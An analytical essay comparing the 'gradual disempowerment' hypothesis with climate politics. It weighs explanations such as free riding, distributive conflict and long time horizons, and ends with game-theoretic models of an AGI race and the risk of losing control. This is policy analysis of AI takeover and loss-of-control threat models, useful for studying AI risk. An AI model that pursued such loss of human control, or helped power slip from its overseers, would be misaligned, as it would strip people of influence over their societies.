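# Where the comparison with climate change fails for AI-driven loss of human influence

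## Gradual loss of influence to AI, and why it is compared with climate change

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work these depend on, without any sudden AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts this with more familiar AI risk scenarios, in which a system turns on its makers or somebody uses it as a weapon. In the gradual scenario, companies, governments and households hand over one task after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply, until very little still depends on people.

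Those who doubt that people would notice and stop a gradual loss of influence to AI often point to climate change, a danger that scientists have described for decades while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising. How well the comparison holds depends on details of both cases, starting with what the hypothesis about AI claims.

### What the hypothesis claims

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the example of a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy one, although the farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas who provide it have mostly never met that person and work largely for their own benefit. The customer gets the coffee by paying for it, with money that comes mainly from the customer's own work. In an economy like this, what people want matters because their work is valuable.

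Kulveit and colleagues argue that large systems such as markets and governments serve people reasonably well, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. These systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, choosing what to buy, going on strike and boycotting companies. They also depend on human labour and thought, so a system that treats people badly enough begins to fail. Culture works in a similar way, since an ideology that ruins the community that carries it tends to disappear too. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

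AI could take away the influence people have because they are needed. If machines do the work, then by default money stops flowing mainly to workers, and employers no longer have to keep people healthy, trained or willing. People's deliberate attempts to exert influence also weaken. A strike has no force once a machine can do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott by people with little income costs a company little. The reply that people will still be able to vote and choose what to buy is therefore weaker than it first seems, because on this account much of the strength of those tools came from people being needed.

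The remaining claims are about how the damage would spread. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The systems also affect one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and swaying public opinion, and so earn more. If the economy, culture and the state all drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. This disempowerment could be relative, where people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute, where they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

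No one has to intend any of this. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose its market to one that does not. An employer pays social contributions and at least a minimum wage for each worker, and almost nothing comparable for an AI system. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers even more dependent on the machines. The argument depends most on the idea that being needed has protected people more than formal rights have. Kulveit and colleagues support this idea with historical examples, such as oil-funded states that are less accountable to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. Readers who think that constitutions and habits of self-government would hold up even if people were no longer needed have the best reason to reject the argument.

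The same six authors presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It is a position paper, which argues for a view and does not report an experiment.

### A prediction beside a measurement

Kulveit and colleagues write almost entirely about what could, might or would probably happen. They suggest quantities to track but give no figures over time showing that human influence has already fallen. The two economic figures they give describe the economy before any such decline: consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP at around 60% for over a century.

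By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, says in its *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 40 global datasets for *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. They put human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average, rising by 0.27 °C per decade.

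This makes inaction on gradual disempowerment harder to interpret than inaction on climate change. A government that does too little about warming can no longer respectably claim not to know whether it exists. But when a government does little about gradual disempowerment, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is neglecting a real danger or has considered the argument and found it unconvincing.

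### How climate change entered the debate about AI

The comparison reached a wide public in 2023, but at first it had little to do with gradual disempowerment. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, as Fortune (2023) reported. He was referring to machines growing beyond human control and people using AI to divide societies.

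That October, shortly before the British government held a summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that oversight of AI could begin with a body like the IPCC, as Milmo reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023). The former Google executive Eric Schmidt and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had recently called for something similar, according to the International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. In remarks that Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reproduces, Hassabis said the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change, and added, "We can't afford the same delay with AI."

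The response to climate change came late even though the IPCC existed, so a copy of the IPCC can't be enough to prevent a late response to AI. Hassabis did treat it only as a first step, to be followed by an international research centre and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He added that none of the regulatory analogies for AI was "directly applicable". The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a survey of 55 analogies, warns that anyone who proposes an institution modelled on the IPCC also implicitly compares AI with the climate, and that this comparison influences what policymakers think needs solving and whether they think it can be done. Using the IPCC as a model arguably also assumes that the main thing governments lack is an agreed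 account of the science.

AI now has a rough equivalent of the IPCC. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, and its 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. Its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can present evidence to governments but must leave policy decisions to them. Among other things, the panel warns that concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability, and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Both warnings overlap with the concern about gradual disempowerment, but neither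 makes the same claim.

At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres warned that governments and the public will have a shrinking say in where AI leads if it keeps developing without common rules. He told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know," and added that what happens with the science "is now up to all of us."

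### The awareness-action gap

The awareness-action gap is the distance between how widely a danger is known and how much is done about it, judged against what would be enough to avert it. A country can therefore pass many laws and still have a wide gap if those laws fall far short of what would avert the danger. Climate change is an example. Forster and colleagues found signs that growth in carbon dioxide emissions is slowing, so something is being done, but average greenhouse gas emissions over 2015–2024 were higher than in any earlier decade, at 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

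It is unclear what action on AI would be enough. In the interview that Fortune quoted, Hinton thought the cure for climate change was obvious ("just stop burning carbon") but could name no such cure for AI. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Anyone who calls the gap between awareness and action on AI wide is therefore judging that the danger is real and that current efforts would not be enough, and the figure for awareness doesn't establish either.

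To do enough about the danger, people have to know of it, want to act, and be able to. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

A minister may have heard of "gradual disempowerment" but have no way to tell whether it is happening in their country. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before making large decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

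People can understand the danger and still not want to act. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies building AI already have reason to resist some regulation because of their future profits, and that states compete over AI for economic and strategic advantage. Better information would not necessarily change the minds of people in these positions.

Governments must also be able to act. The UN panel judges that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. A government without that expertise could be alarmed and determined to act, yet have little means of doing so. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

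Kulveit and colleagues combine knowing and acting in a single question, whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." The first reason they give is mainly about the ability to act. Economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce each other, so an attempt to hold one of them back meets resistance from the others. They add only in their conclusion that the harms may be of kinds people struggle to recognise in advance, which would be a failure of knowing. The distinction matters in practice because another scientific panel might help a great deal if people do not know about the problem, but will help little if they already know and cannot act.

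### What an analogy can support

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes an argument from analogy as one that starts with known similarities between a source case and a target case. The source has a further feature, so the argument concludes that the target plausibly has that feature too, or something like it. Here the source is climate change, the target is gradual disempowerment, and the further feature is a long period in which many people know about the problem and too few act. The known similarities might include damage that builds up from many separately sensible decisions, and industries that would lose money if the damage stopped.

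The conclusion of an argument from analogy never follows with certainty, and adding more resemblances does little to strengthen it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in 1964. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do too, because the resemblance, though real, has nothing to do with gathering in groups.

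On the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 account, a resemblance is relevant only if the shared features are causally related, in the source case, to the feature one wants to carry over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as somewhat too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract it, without knowing of a cause that linked them. Franklin could test his prediction, but nobody can test in advance how governments will respond to gradual disempowerment, and a single source case doesn't establish a pattern. The inference "Climate policy was slow, so AI policy will be slow" therefore has little support until someone explains why climate policy was slow and shows that the same cause operates in the case of AI.

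A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases that changes what can be inferred from one to the other. Many differences don't affect the inference. For example, carbon dioxide is a gas and AI models are software, but nothing about political delay follows from that. Other differences rule out the analogy. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts how physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with a flowing fluid, then discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable after that discovery because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

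Where the analogy with climate change fails, the outlook for AI may be better or worse. There is reason to expect faster action on AI if a cause of delay in climate policy is missing, but the outlook is worse if AI brings an obstacle that climate policy never faced.

Whether the comparison works also depends on how strong a conclusion one draws from it. Climate change is enough to refute the belief that people who know of a danger always act in time, because that takes only one counterexample, whether or not it resembles AI. Predicting that the gap for AI will be about as wide, or last about as long, requires matching causes and a fair amount of knowledge about both cases. Philosophers disagreed on similar grounds about an old argument for life on other planets. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that the other planets may have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth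 does. The philosopher Susan Stebbing later found the argument "not unplausible", because Reid concluded so little. John Stuart Mill gave it no weight, because people knew so little about the planets. Both responses apply to the comparison between climate change and gradual disempowerment, and Mill's becomes stronger as the prediction becomes more exact.

The comparison therefore has to be made one cause at a time, using the explanations for slow action on climate change. If those causes are also present in AI, and AI adds obstacles of its own, the climate explanations will understate the gap between awareness and action on AI. If some of the causes are absent and nothing comparable takes their place, the explanations will overstate it.

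## The view that the climate explanations carry over to AI

A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because both carry a risk of catastrophe, even if a small one, affect the whole world, and could do irreversible damage. The essay is mainly about superintelligent machines and mass job losses, so it overlaps only partly with gradual disempowerment. It ends with a complaint that good policies, such as carbon prices, go unused in the United States year after year, and the question of whether the same will happen to AI policy.

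Two of those resemblances do little to answer that question, because a catastrophic or irreversible danger gives governments, if anything, a reason to hurry. The danger's global reach is more relevant, because each government can hope that others will pay to deal with it. That is one of the standard explanations for slow climate policy. Others concern the people who would lose from such a policy, the long delay before the harm arrives, and the fact that those who must act also cause the problem. These explanations lead to quite different expectations for AI.

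### How wide the climate gap is

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the emissions cuts countries have pledged with the cuts needed to limit warming. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints UNEP's summary of the October 2026 edition, which puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, give or take 5.5 billion. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5 °C of warming. In the best case it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100, which would require countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their latest pledges, if kept in full, would cut emissions by 11–15%, which is also well short of the 24% needed to stay below 2 °C.

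The world would still warm by 2.6 °C this century if the pledges were fully met, and by 2.8 °C under current policies alone, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). According to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), the current-policy figure fell from 3.1 °C in UNEP's 2024 report to 2.8 °C in the 2025 one, though a change of method accounted for 0.1 °C of the drop. The figure did not fall again in 2026.

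Total carbon dioxide emissions are projected to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, and *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026) points out that this is more than in any earlier year. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Part of that fall comes from the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, and the researchers expect this part to be short-lived. The total still rises because peat fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia have pushed up emissions from land use.

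Lack of public demand does not easily explain why governments hold back on climate change. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024. They found that 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight it. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and "more" may mean very little more. Still, majorities that large make it implausible that governments hold back because most of their citizens want them to.

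Climate action has been real but partial. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projected warming for this century was 3–3.5 °C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries but rose by 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others.

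Anyone who expects AI to follow the same pattern should therefore expect governments to hold summits and pass laws that have some measurable effect, but to act late and do too little. If no government did anything, that would be worse than the comparison implies.

### Free riding between states

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever someone emits it. A country that cuts its emissions therefore bears the full cost but shares the benefit with every other country, and each country does best if the others cut while it keeps emitting. This is called free riding, and a small model can describe it exactly.

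Suppose ten equal countries each gain *b* from every tonne of emissions that any of them cuts. Each further tonne costs a country more to cut. Cutting *q* tonnes costs *cq*²/2, so the next tonne costs about *cq*. A country that considers only its own gain stops at *b*/*c* tonnes, where the next tonne would cost more than *b*. If all ten agreed to count one another's gains as well, each would cut 10*b*/*c* tonnes, which is best for all of them and ten times what each cuts without an agreement.

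A government solves this problem at home by taxing people and paying for the shared benefit. No authority can tax states in this way, and Chen and Zeckhauser write in *Collective action in an asymmetric world* that without one, "significant under-provision must be expected". The climate record is consistent with this, since the Paris Agreement has no strong means of enforcement and the pledges under it add up to far too little. But this is weak evidence for the explanation, because the record would look much the same if governments held back for some other reason.

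In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger tested the free-riding explanation more directly. They reasoned that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would match their efforts to those of others and do nothing until a treaty stopped others from shirking. They found instead that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without a treaty.

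Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither pattern, so the test could not tell whether free riding was at work. The ten-country model supports their reply. Each country cuts *b*/*c* tonnes without any treaty, whatever the other nine do, but that amount is far too small. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintained that such evidence was still lacking. The 2020 findings don't rule out free riding, but the theory gains no support from being compatible with so many observations.

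Some later evidence fits the theory less well. In many versions of the model, a country does less when others do more, because the remaining danger is smaller. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found instead that countries' efforts rise together over time. Melnick attributes this to governments learning from one another that a green transition works and is economically worthwhile. Cheaper solar panels could also produce the pattern by simultaneously making every country more willing to act. Under either explanation, fear of being exploited doesn't seem to be the main influence on countries' efforts.

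Public opinion gives a similar impression. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger) reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions. One government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy among people abroad only when the pledge was unconditional. A public determined to free ride would have seen such a pledge as a reason to do less. However, voters do not set climate policy directly, so a government may still reason as the theory supposes.

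Applied to AI, the explanation implies that each country will restrain AI only as far as doing so benefits that country, and that an enforceable agreement would lead to much more restraint. It fits best where the harm crosses borders, for instance where AI products from one country reshape work and culture in another. It fits less well where a country is protecting its own citizens' influence over their government, because most of the benefit stays at home, which gives the country a reason to act that a small country cutting its emissions lacks.

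A state may still hold back from restricting AI because of the rivalry between states that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This differs from free riding, because a competitor fears that others won't restrain themselves, while a free rider is happy for them to do so. Both problems call for an agreement between states, but a competitor has more reason to join one, since it would restrain itself if it could be sure that the others would too.

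### Conflict inside countries

Aklin and Mildenberger's own explanation is distributive conflict, a political fight between those who would lose and those who would gain from a policy. When a coal mine closes, its owners and workers lose a great deal, and soon. They know who they are and have a strong reason to organise. Far more people gain, but each gains a little, much of it later, and few of them will change their vote over it. Government policy then depends mainly on which side is stronger at home.

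Many researchers have adopted this view. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews 72 articles from 21 journals and finds that the field has moved from explanations based on free riding towards ones based on distributive conflict, particularly since the Paris Agreement. This shift could partly reflect academic fashion, but the review also describes studies that trace the effect of losses on politics.

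In Spain, a "just transition agreement" compensated coal workers' communities for the end of their industry, and it led to electoral support among the workers concerned. When Milan banned polluting cars without compensating the affected owners, those owners shifted towards the populist party Lega. In both places people responded to what the policy did to them, and the explanation doesn't depend on what other countries were doing. These two local cases show the mechanism operating, but they can't show that organised losers explain the worldwide shortfall.

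Firms outside the highest-emitting industries did most of the lobbying against climate policy in the United States, according to a study that Sprinz and Tørstad summarise. Companies that sell to polluters or buy from them also stand to lose. Other firms lobby for costly rules because they can adapt more cheaply than their rivals and expect to take customers from them. High-emitting companies in Europe supported the European Union's carbon market more than low-emitting ones did while its rules were lenient, but opposition grew as the rules became stricter.

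Applied to AI, these findings suggest that resistance will come from every firm that has built AI into its work, as well as from those that develop it. They also suggest that companies will accept mild rules, and sometimes ask for them, but fight strict ones. The Resources essay notes that AI companies have for years urged the US government to intervene, and treats this as encouraging. If distributive conflict explains the delay, these appeals are poor evidence of how the companies would respond to a limit that stopped them from replacing workers.

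The remedy carries over less well than the diagnosis. Spain compensated people who would lose from the climate policy so that they would stop resisting it. The essay proposes similar-sounding measures for AI, including wage insurance, perhaps a universal basic income, and a permanent public fund that invests a share of AI profits, as Norway and Alaska do with oil money. But workers whom AI replaces are harmed by the problem itself and would gain from limits on AI. Paying them protects them against absolute disempowerment for as long as the payments last, but makes them less likely to demand such limits. It also gives them an income without making anyone need their work, which is the condition Kulveit and colleagues worry about in oil-funded states. To copy the climate remedy, a government would have to compensate the firms and investors that lose from restrictions on AI, and voters may find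 that much harder to accept.

Distributive conflict can also favour action. Workers in industries threatened by climate policy often oppose it, whereas workers threatened by AI are natural supporters of restraining it. The essay predicts that voters will reward anti-AI candidates if job losses are severe, and cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of possible investment in US data centres. The explanation implies that results will vary by country with the strength of each side, so a country with strong unions and few AI firms might act early.

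### Whether a treaty would be enough

If free riding is the cause, governments would like to do more but are afraid to act alone, and a treaty with inspections and penalties removes the reason for that fear. If organised opposition is the cause, the treaty has to get past the opponents twice, when parliament ratifies it and when the government carries it out. A coal company's mine still becomes worthless if a foreign coal company is closing too, so the company has no reason to drop its objections, though it might mind a little less if the two compete.

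In the second case, distributive conflict, a treaty can help by giving supporters at home something to hold their government to. But a treaty isn't enough, and negotiating it may take effort away from winning over or outvoting the people who would lose from action. Distributive conflict does leave room for a country to act before the rest of the world, as long as the supporters of action win there.

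The two explanations can also be stages of a single process. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, argues that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. It concludes that states fail to cooperate as a result. On this account, the failure between states has a domestic source, and diplomats can't fix it until someone has dealt with the lobbying.

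A government may refuse to restrain its AI industry because of a rival state or because the industry opposes limits. If the rival credibly agreed to limits, a government that had refused because of the rival should be willing to follow, but one that had refused because of its industry would find some other reason not to. Until then, an outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, since "our rivals won't stop" can be either a sincere worry or a convenient argument.

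### Harm that comes after the next election

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, emphasises time. In *Long Problems* (2024), he defines a long problem as one that "spans more than one human lifetime". According to a review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he argues that politics handles such problems badly for three reasons. First, action has to come well before its results, so the burdens are certain and immediate while the benefits are uncertain and delayed, which encourages those who would bear the burdens to obstruct it. Second, most of the people who would benefit aren't there to argue for it. Third, an institution that suits the problem today may remain in place after the problem has changed. Hale adds that the worse things get, the less attention people have for the long term, because they are busy coping with the present damage.

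Even a government that cares about the distant future has trouble committing to long-term policies. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan for a later period stops being the best plan once that period arrives. Suppose a government announces a steep carbon tax for 2035. The government of 2035 will face voters who have to pay the tax, and may well cancel it. Companies can foresee this, so they don't invest as if the tax were coming, and by 2035 the tax would do more harm than it needed to. Many countries solved a similar problem with inflation by letting independent central banks set interest rates. Sprinz and Tørstad point out that governments have been far less willing to delegate climate policy, and that even the European Union has never created an independent climate regulator. Edwards (2023), in *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, stresses that climate policy can always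 be reversed and that large reversals have already happened.

The evidence on elections is mixed. Among the studies Sprinz and Tørstad review, one finds that democratic leaders who face binding term limits sign fewer international environmental agreements. Another links free and fair elections to worse environmental outcomes and civil liberties to better ones. Yet democracies on average adopt more climate measures than autocracies, even though autocrats have less reason to think about the next vote. Short terms of office therefore can't be the whole explanation. They may matter mostly because they give organised opponents regular chances to undo what a previous government did.

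How far this explanation applies to AI depends on how fast people lose influence. If the loss took a lifetime or more, gradual disempowerment would be a long problem in Hale's sense, and governments would probably leave it to their successors. It would not be a long problem if the loss took ten or twenty years, because most of the people who stood to lose would be alive now and able to vote, and a minister could expect to be blamed. The Resources essay makes this contrast between climate change and AI, on the grounds that some experts expect AI catastrophes within several years. Those experts have more sudden disasters in mind, so their forecasts are little help in estimating how long a gradual loss would take.

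Rapid change in AI would worsen one of Hale's difficulties, that rules can stop fitting the problem they were written for. A carbon tax designed in 1995 would still roughly fit the climate problem today, because the gas it taxes has not changed. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 may have little bearing on AI agents that do a whole department's work. Rapid change would therefore give governments a stronger motive to act in time, but it would also make their rules less likely to stay useful.

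Announcing limits in advance could also backfire. Economists have described a "green paradox", in which fossil fuel producers who expect strict rules later extract more now. AI companies that expected a ban on replacing certain workers would have the same incentive to replace them before it took effect. Sprinz and Tørstad report that high extraction costs and limited capacity often weaken the effect for fossil fuels. A shortage of computing power might weaken it for AI.

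### When those who must solve the problem also cause it

In 2012 Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld described climate change as a "super wicked" problem. Planners had long called a problem "wicked" if it has no clear definition and no final solution. Levin and colleagues added four features: time is running out, no central authority can deal with the problem, policy discounts the future irrationally, and the people trying to end the problem are also causing it. The lack of an authority is already part of the free-riding explanation, and the neglect of the future is part of Hale's. The distinctive feature is that the people causing the problem also have to solve it.

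A distributive conflict is between groups with different interests, such as a coal company and a climate campaign. Here, the same person or institution has conflicting interests. A voter who wants lower emissions may still drive to the polling station. A finance ministry may have to tax fuel out of use while needing the revenue from fuel taxes. Climate policy can stall even if nobody opposes it, because every supporter can have a good reason to make an exception.

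Levin and colleagues made a conceptual argument for this but did not test it. Two findings fit their argument. In the 125-country survey, the share of people who wanted more government action was 20 percentage points larger than the share who would give 1% of their own income. A study of fuel taxes and subsidies in 157 countries, cited by Sprinz and Tørstad, found that changes over time followed governments' need for revenue, whatever their political system, as we would expect if governments treat fossil fuels partly as a source of money. But neither finding shows how much of the delay this dependence explains.

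Since people can't rely on their future selves to be strict, Levin and colleagues recommended policies that are hard to reverse and that gain supporters over time. The Dutch solar programme works this way, though it may not have been designed to. It lets households offset the electricity they use in winter with what they produce in summer. In 2023 the Dutch parliament considered abolishing the programme because panels had become cheap, but kept it because so many people had already bought them.

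The overlap seems at least as strong for AI. Governments that would have to limit AI are using it to run themselves, much of the expertise they need is in the companies they would regulate, and workers who fear being replaced by AI may rely on it to keep up with colleagues. On this view, many people will support limits in general but seek exemptions for their own use. The Dutch example also suggests that technologies, like policies, gain defenders once enough people depend on them. If households and public services come to depend on AI as Dutch homeowners depend on the solar scheme, a parliament may be unable to adopt a limit in ten years that it could adopt today.

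### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed other factors, such as discounting the future, misjudging how many others care, backlash against visible carbon costs, and the strength of protest movements. The four explanations above are the most useful for comparing the two cases because each gives a cause to look for in AI. More than one can be true, and the evidence for distributive conflict is the most direct. The table's predictions for AI are inferences from research on climate politics.

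| Explanation | Prediction for AI | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding between states | Each country restrains AI only as far as this pays at home, and does much more once an enforceable agreement exists. | A treaty with inspections and penalties |
| Distributive conflict | Firms that build or use AI accept mild rules and fight strict ones, with or without a treaty. Results differ between countries with the strength of each side. | Stronger domestic coalitions, and compensation for those who would lose from limits |
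| Delay between cause and harm | Governments postpone limits, or reverse them after elections, if the harm is decades away. If it comes sooner they have more reason to act, but their rules go out of date faster. | Bodies that outlast a government and can update the rules |
| "Super wicked" problem | People and governments that favour limits keep relying on AI, and limits become harder to adopt as reliance grows. | Early rules that are hard to reverse and gain supporters over time |

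## The view that the gap will be wider for AI

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed hopes for an international treaty on AI safety by asking how the climate treaties had gone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his remark that climate change "seems like a dramatically easier problem compared to this." He thought that a country a few months behind in AI might stay behind for good, so every government would be tempted to break the treaty. If he is right, AI policy is likely to do worse than climate policy, which already has a poor record.

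The July 2025 essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* uses payoff tables to make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.

### The payoffs compared

The essay describes two players, which could be states or companies, each deciding whether to hold back. It ranks the results for each player and for humanity from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers give only an order, so a 4 is not twice as good as a 2. Each cell below lists the ranks for player A, player B and humanity, in that order.

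| What the players do | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Only A holds back | 1, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2 |
| Only B holds back | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| Neither holds back | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

In the short-term climate game, two countries that both cut emissions each get a 3, because they pay for the cuts but benefit from a steadier climate. A country that free rides on the other's cuts gets a 4. The country that cuts alone gets a 1, and humanity gets a 2 because half the problem remains. If neither cuts, each country gets a 2 and humanity gets a 1. Polluting is better for each country whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries pollute and get a 2 although both could have had a 3.

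The essay argues that as climate damage mounts, the value of polluting while the other country cuts falls from 4 to 3, and the value of cutting together rises to 4 for everyone. A country that trusts the other to cut then no longer has a reason to cheat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but could each catch a rabbit alone. Trust is still necessary, because a country that expects the other to pollute does better by polluting too (2 rather than 1).

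For AGI, holding back together is the best outcome for humanity (4) but only the second best for each player (3). If one player goes ahead while the other waits, the first gets a 4, because it might gain lasting security and most of the income from automation, while the other gets a 1 and may permanently lose its influence. If both race, each gets a 2 and humanity gets a 1. The players' payoffs are the same as in the short-term climate game, so the argument depends on the claim that they will not change for AGI.

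The essay gives three reasons why the players would not cooperate. First, overfishing eventually leaves no one with a profit, but using AI does not deplete it, and a leader may even extend its lead. Second, the race could end after one round, leaving no chance to punish a player who cheats. Third, neither player can easily see how far the other has got or how careful it is being.

This contrast is probably too hopeful about climate change. In the ten-country model of free riding, worse damage raises each country's gain from every tonne cut, so each country cuts more, but still only a tenth of what would be best for all ten. Turning that dilemma into a stag hunt also requires a change such as penalties for cheating or cheaper clean energy. Climate change may therefore have stayed closer to the AGI column than the essay suggests.

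### Whether the racer wins anything

The essay also raises an objection to its own argument. A player that races alone gets a 4 only if it keeps control of what it builds, and hurrying makes that less likely. If the risk of losing control is high enough, racing alone is worth closer to 1, and holding back together for a 3 is better. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts by assuming that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, which might lead the United States to race. It argues that on the same assumptions a race risks great-power war and loss of control, so the real difficulty is getting states to trust each other.

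*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how high the risk of losing control must be for a player to do better by holding back when its rival holds back. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control, *W* the value of winning and *D* the harm if control is lost, with a world where nobody builds superintelligence valued at zero. A player that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is below zero whenever *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the risk has to exceed 10%. If the two are equal in size, it has to exceed 50%.

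*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing is the best reply to a racing rival only once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

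Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the value of the prize for a different reason. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and rivals can steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their numbers a nervous government might still race, because racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races (1 rather than 0). They reply that a country that refrains makes its rival less likely to race, an effect that a payoff table doesn't capture.

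So the dilemma need not be permanent. By the essay's own account, it lasts only while both players believe they can race and win. That belief may be hard to change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

The objection also applies less to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden loss of control. It depends on the risk that a racer's AI will disobey, but in the gradual scenario every AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Each owner then gets the benefits they raced for, at least for some years, and people lose influence because so many owners make the same choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this kind of voluntary handover as a separate catastrophic risk and point out that making AI obedient would not be enough to remove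 it.

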